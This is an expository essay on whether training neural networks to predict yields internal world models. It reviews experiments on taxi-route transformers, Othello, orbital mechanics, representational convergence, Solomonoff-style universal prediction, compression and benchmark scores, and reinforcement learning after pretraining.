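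All three models predicted a legal turn almost every time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of examples. Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. On this test, which they called compression, a perfect score is 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less. When they drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above others.

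They also proved that exact prediction would have ruled out these poor maps. If, after every legal history, a predictor gives positive probability to all the legal next turns and to no others, it accepts exactly the legal routes. So the maps could be poor only because the models' predictions were slightly wrong somewhere.

A predictor can make very few errors without having learned any structure. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players keep going until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

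In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map inside the random-walk model than its routes suggested. They averaged the residual stream over many visits to each intersection to get a signature for that intersection. By matching against these signatures, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time. They also showed that the model uses this map to choose turns. When they replaced the signature of the taxi's position with that of an intersection next to its destination, the model chose the turn that would be right from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they used signatures of random intersections.

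Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to interference between the signatures, more than 4,500 of which share a small part of the residual stream. When the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination, the correct signature weakens and the model can mistake one intersection for another. These situations make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the positions in one of the tests. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and could read the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the correct signature after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so interference explains part of the failure, but much of it remained after this repair.

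This reply doesn't help the other two models. The table combines results from both groups. To create the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Valid routes with detours | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest on altered maps | about 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
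| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The values in the last column for the first two models are much lower than the 90% from Vafa and colleagues' probe. They aren't directly comparable, because the 90% is an average over examples, while the column shows how many intersections the signatures identify at least 90% of the time.

Defenders of prediction can fairly blame the narrow data. Data containing only shortest routes never shows a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, so log loss on that data doesn't depend on what a model would predict after one. The two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues also differ in how narrow their training data was. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games gives the same treatment to different openings that lead to the same board, and plays on almost perfectly after forced moves. The network trained on championship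 games does neither, although the two score about equally on the usual tests.

The amount of structure also depends on choices unrelated to the source. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues trained two otherwise similar networks on random walks, one with this extra goal and one without. A probe could recover 94.8% of the streets it was tested on from the network with the extra goal, and 81.9% from the one without. Both networks also got lost less often than the large random-walk model, even though the network without the extra goal had no better a map than that model. A network's map and its skill in using the map can evidently improve separately.

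### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

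The researchers then trained the network further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass through the cosine of a cosine and didn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

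This test measures inductive bias because it depends on how the network generalizes from a little new data. Vafa and colleagues used a simpler version on networks that had learned to predict a walker's moves along a line of five positions. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different histories that ended in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. Both had always predicted legal moves, so two predictors can be equally good by that standard and still have quite different inductive biases.

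In Othello, training on moves didn't improve the transformer's score, which was 0.70 with training and 0.71 without. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks learn only as much of the board as they need for the next move. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often the same as those on the real one.

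The force test may be partly unfair to the network. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but hardly changes its orbit, as long as the planet is much lighter than its sun. A network given only positions therefore has almost no information about the planet's mass, and can predict the orbit without it. The theory of causal states would lead us to expect an optimal predictor to ignore the mass. But this can't fully explain the errors in the formulas, because they also got the effect of distance wrong.

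In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the first experiment fed positions to the network. It sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. They instead supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct its own errors.

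The improved network's representation depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with about 0.9. With only the last two, the R² rose to 0.999 for the forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. So the same source and penalty produced something like Kepler's model in one network and something like Newton's in the other.

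The network with the longer view also made better forecasts, so choosing the better predictor would mean getting the ellipses. The force law appeared only after the researchers removed information that helps prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They speculate, plausibly, that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They also acknowledge that a linear probe finds only what the researcher already knows to look for.

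### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the experiments so far, the networks' predictions differed at least slightly, so a critic could attribute any internal differences to the remaining errors. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing networks with effectively identical outputs. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour, so a picture of all the points shows the network's output for every input.

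One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while software mutated the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layers and connections, gave it random weights, and trained it to copy the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making many small adjustments that reduce the error. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

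The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reuses the same information for both halves. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the skull recognizable. The copy has no symmetric pattern in any layer before the output, and changing any of its weights distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization fractured, because it represents a single fact in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with each other.

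Kumar and colleagues tried another set of combinations of neurons and also changed the weights in random directions. The copy still looked disorganized, and the bred network still produced sensible skulls. These results are evidence against the objection that the copy might be just as orderly if we looked at combinations of its neurons instead of single neurons, much as Othello-GPT's board became easy to read with different labels.

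The pair shows that the function a network computes doesn't determine its internal parts, even when both networks have the same layout. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because it involves only one picture, the copy had to learn nothing else, and people had selected the bred network's ancestors over many generations. Kumar and colleagues look for signs of the same problem in GPT-3, which counted pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They accept that larger models make fewer such mistakes, and argue that the disorder could remain after the mistakes disappear. That is possible, but only an internal examination could then confirm it.

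### Do large models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the opposite view in 2024, that large models become more alike inside as they improve. They claimed that capable networks approach a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

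The test used images paired with captions. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each pair, we find the ten images whose lists are closest to the image's and the ten captions whose lists are closest to the caption's, then count how many pairs appear in both groups. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall layout of all the lists. On both kinds of measure, better language models matched vision models more closely.

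Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend comes from the size of the models. Models with longer lists of numbers get higher CKA scores even if their contents are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a good match, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times, computed the best match each time, and took the score that only 5% of shuffles would exceed as the new zero. If the original score is *s* and this threshold is *τ*, the corrected score is

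$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are or how the whole space is arranged. These correlations measure how steadily similarity rises with ability, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the models share most neighbours.

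Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later disputed the negative half of this conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, so whether the overall arrangements converge remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is closer to Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. It extends the comparison to distances measured along curved surfaces and finds that the relations between items converge, but the distances do not.

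Researchers also disagree about what any convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "already overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that a similarity score can't distinguish a shared representation of the world from a spurious correlation, and suggests examining how networks use their representations in particular tasks. The taxi experiments support that suggestion, because editing the taxi's position revealed far more about the model's map than its routes did.

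Even if the neighbourhoods do converge, prediction may not be the cause. The vision models in these comparisons had various training goals, including matching images to captions, and many were never trained to predict what comes next. Models might all place a photograph of a husky near one of a wolf because they all learned from human photographs and writing. Two models could also have the same neighbours throughout but compute them in quite different ways, like the two networks that draw the same skull.

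### What low loss does and does not determine

The more often a distinction matters, the more strongly log loss pushes a network to learn it. In the taxi model, the situations that cause most confusion make up 0.1% of the training data. If the model lost five extra bits in each of them, its average loss would rise by only 0.005 bits per turn. The model can score that close to the optimum and still get lost on a long drive. A low average loss therefore guarantees that the model has learned the distinctions that matter often, but is little evidence that it has learned those that rarely matter. Training on a broader source, such as random walks instead of shortest routes, makes more of those distinctions matter often.

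Even zero regret wouldn't determine how a network represents the distinctions it makes, such as whether it stores discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

Networks trained by similar methods often end up with similar representations. Prediction can explain only part of this similarity, because the networks also share a design, a training method and often much of their data. To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers would have to compare networks that predict equally well but have little else in common. The two skull networks come closest to such a comparison, and their insides are very different.

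## Measurements of whether neural networks behave like universal predictors

Solomonoff's mixture favours short programs, and no computer can run it. A neural network might still have a similar bias, because of either its design or its training. If the bias comes from the design, it should be present before training.

### The bias of untrained networks

Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). They used Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. Seven inputs can form 128 different lists, so we can write each function as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

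The researchers repeatedly gave networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. Functions with simpler strings were more probable, where simplicity was measured by how far a standard compression method could shorten the string. Very regular functions, such as "always no", came up far more often than irregular ones. If the design favoured no function over another, the researchers would almost never have seen the same function twice.

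The bias toward simple functions has to be strong to help a learner, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability fell more slowly than that, most of the total probability would still go to complicated functions. Mingard and colleagues found that the fall in probability roughly cancels the growth in the number of functions. When they weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, the networks generalized worse at learning simple functions. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that changing the bias changes what the network learns.

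A compression method detects only some of the patterns that a program could exploit. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but standard compressors cannot shorten them. A network that predicts those digits no better than random ones may be biased towards some kinds of regularity, but it is not biased towards short programs in general.

Ebtekar and colleagues mention a possible cause of the bias. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that, in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried random weights until the network fit the data would therefore probably find one of these functions, and in experiments this method generalizes well. But a narrow network isn't quite the same as a short program, which can repeat a loop a billion times, while a signal passes through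 each layer of a simple network only once. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

Training could give a network the preference for short programs that its design lacks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that Solomonoff's mixture is the best predictor of a source that picks programs by tossing coins and emits their outputs. A network trained on such outputs with log loss should therefore approach the mixture if it is large enough and training finds the right weights. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network has to infer the rule behind each new sequence from the sequence itself.

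The researchers wrote the programs in a universal language with seven instructions. Some programs can run forever, so they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They compared five network designs, including transformers and LSTMs, in three sizes each.

They also trained networks on a source for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. The probability of each binary digit depends on the digits just before it, and a random tree determines how many of them matter. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact mixture over all such trees up to a chosen depth. On sequences of 256 digits, the largest transformer had the same regret as this algorithm. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that computes nearly the same function as an optimal mixture.

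The match didn't extend to longer sequences. At 1,024 digits the transformers did badly, and the LSTMs did best. The exact algorithm works at any length, so the transformer had matched it only in the situations it was trained on.

For the random programs, nobody can calculate the mixture's loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit. They took the program that had generated a sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and calculated the most bits the mixture could lose. All the networks lost fewer bits than this limit, without having seen the programs. But the limit is loose, so this is weak evidence that they predict as well as the mixture. Suppose the shortened program is 60 bits long, but a 10-bit program could print the same sequence. The mixture loses at most 10 bits on it, so a network that loses 40 bits beats the limit of 60 and is still at least 30 bits worse than the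 mixture.

The networks trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on tasks they hadn't trained on, such as reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that they can't guarantee that their networks come close to the mixture's universality, and that random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about. Sampling programs from a different distribution can help. In their programming language, it raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a change produces the Solomonoff mixture of another universal machine, so choosing the distribution of training programs amounts to choosing a reference machine.

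*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for this kind of training. The learner spreads its initial weights over possible universal machines as well as over programs, and no computer can run it either.

### Why a small average error can hide a large one

A network that comes very close to the mixture on average may still lose the mixture's guarantee for particular sources. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose expected total log loss on the training mixture is within *η* bits of the best possible. They prove that, for a source with weight *w*, the predictor's error can exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount proportional to *η*/*w*. The weighted average of this excess over all sources is only proportional to *η*.

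Suppose *η* is 1 bit and a source has a weight of one in a million. Its sequences are completely predictable and start with an opening that almost no other source produces. After that opening, the network could treat the next million digits as coin tosses and lose a million bits. The opening appears in about one in a million training sequences, so this fault adds only about one bit to the average loss, but the network still loses the full million bits when someone uses it on that source.

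Under Solomonoff's weights, each extra bit in a source's shortest program doubles the possible error in predicting that source. Li and Teng prove that the error can be this large for infinitely many sources. A low average loss therefore can't rule out such faults in real networks, though the theorem doesn't show that real networks have them. The taxi model's navigation failures in rare situations suggest that the risk is a practical one.

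Li and Teng also give a reason to train more often on rare but important sources. If no source is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most proportional to log *C* + *Cη*. Raising the training weight of a neglected source lowers *C* and therefore this limit on the error.

### Learning which programs to train on

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a generator network writes programs for a universal machine, and a learner network trains to predict their outputs. Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

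The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for outputs that the learner found hard to predict. But a generator could get that reward by adding random bytes, from which the learner can learn nothing. They instead chose a reward that is high when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Outputs the learner can already predict barely change its weights, and noise moves them in unrelated directions, so neither should receive much reward.

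The learner then had to predict text, images, audio and other natural data that it had never seen. Its loss *L* fell as the amount of computation *C* grew, and the researchers fitted the curve

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}$$

Here *E* is the level at which the loss stops falling, *A* sets the scale, and the exponent *b* measures how fast the loss approaches *E*. With an exponent of 0.123, doubling the computation removes about 8% of the remaining gap between the loss and *E*. The table compares some of the exponents with published values for networks trained directly on similar data.

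| Data | Exponent from self-play | Published exponents for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

The exponents measure how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. A network that has never seen English can't predict the name of France's capital, so Cowsik and colleagues expect its loss to level off at a higher value. They also tested only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate by measuring loss on web text and DNA, so the experiment used a little information about natural data.

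The most useful result on universal induction compares the self-play learner with one trained on a fixed distribution of programs. This distribution favours short programs, much as Solomonoff's does, and covers the same programs as the generator. The learner trained on it improved far more slowly and showed little ability to pick up a rule from examples in its input, whereas the self-play learner reached nearly 100% on three such tasks, including reversing strings. The generator had produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. The researchers found none of these in 164 million programs from the fixed distribution.

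Both methods could reach every program, so the difference must come from how they weight the programs. Those weights matter because a learner with limited computing time trains on only a tiny sample of programs and needs that sample to be instructive. A third learner was trained on artificial grammars, which build strings from nested parts as human languages do. It beat self-play on text and code but did worse on images, music and speech, as we would expect if each bias suits some data better than others.

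### Simple relative to what?

In a 2024 paper on no-free-lunch theorems, Micah Goldblum and colleagues use results of this kind to explain why one type of network can learn so many different things. They attribute this to "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". They report that even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences. If most real problems also have simple solutions, a learner with a bias toward simplicity should do well on many of them.

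Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why we should expect the match to continue. Past success can't justify that expectation, because the no-free-lunch argument also applies to a series of problems. They are right about justification, but their objection doesn't weaken the explanation of past success, which depends only on what the datasets and networks were like.

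They also object to crediting the synthetic data alone for the success of the networks trained on random programs. A finite set of training sequences, even one drawn from Solomonoff's mixture, does not determine what a network does with new ones, so the network's design and training method must supply part of the bias. Mingard and colleagues' experiment shows how researchers can look for that part before training.

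Sterkenburg argues that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's mixture on some machine. This suggests that the experiments identify a particular bias in the networks tested, not a universal one. Mingard and colleagues' finding about Boolean functions would be just as informative without any reference to the mixture.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by choosing a reference machine in advance and checking whether a network's probabilities follow program lengths on that machine more closely than they follow other measures, such as the size of an ordinary compressed file. If another measure fit better, the network would have a simplicity bias, but not the one the chosen machine implies.

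### Compression and test scores

Neural networks also let us test whether good prediction goes with what people call intelligence. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues turned language models into compressors using the coding method described at the start. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

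These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the one-gigabyte datasets it compressed. Under a rule like the Hutter Prize's, which counts the size of the decompression program, it would do far worse than PNG. We can ignore the model's size when measuring how well it predicts new data, but not when measuring how much it has learned relative to what it stores. The experiment also only compares compressors with each other, and few people would call a system intelligent because it compresses audio well.

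*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2024), compared how many bits per character about 30 public language models needed to compress text with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher. A straight-line fit accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores.

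A quantity we can calculate without writing any exam questions correlates closely with exam results, which supports the prediction-based definition by Carnap's test of fruitfulness.

The relation may be narrow, though. All the models were language models trained to predict text, and the benchmarks were also text, so we don't know whether the same relation would hold for an octopus or a chess program. Larger models with more training also tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that better prediction causes the ability.

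The correlation also can't show how an intelligent system works inside, because bits per character and exam scores both depend only on a model's outputs. If we replaced a model with a lookup table that gave the same probabilities, its point on the graph wouldn't move. A similar correlation among systems with very different designs would make the concept more fruitful, but would give us even less reason to expect a common internal organization.

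### Training for reward after training for prediction

Huang and colleagues tested models before fine-tuning, when log loss on text was still what training had minimized. Developers now usually continue with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward, for example for a correct answer. A common version subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *π₀* is the original model's probability for an answer *y*, *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is

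$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of the people who write about a question get it right, the rest all make the same mistake, and the original model has learned these frequencies exactly. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a mistake earns 0, and *β* is 1/2, reinforcement learning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.76.

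| Source | Original model's expected log loss | Loss after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What people write (30% correct) | 0.88 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Answer key (always correct) | 1.74 bits | 0.40 bits |

The new model is better at answering the question and worse at predicting what people write. The two sources therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as with the club player and the best chess move. A defender of the prediction-based definition can switch to the answer key as the source, but then someone has to decide which answers are correct. Measuring bits per character on ordinary text doesn't require that decision.

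The gains from reward can be large. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it trained by reinforcement learning. The rewards were for correct answers and for following a set format, and none depended on predicting text. The model's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

Training on prediction might still limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a success if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model select more reliably among solutions it could already produce. If so, the model's ability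 would still depend heavily on what it learned through prediction, even though its final loss on ordinary text might no longer reflect that ability.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. After much longer reinforcement learning, their model solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among solutions the model can already produce and long training can add new ones. In that case, the more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less a model's log loss before that training will predict what it can eventually do.
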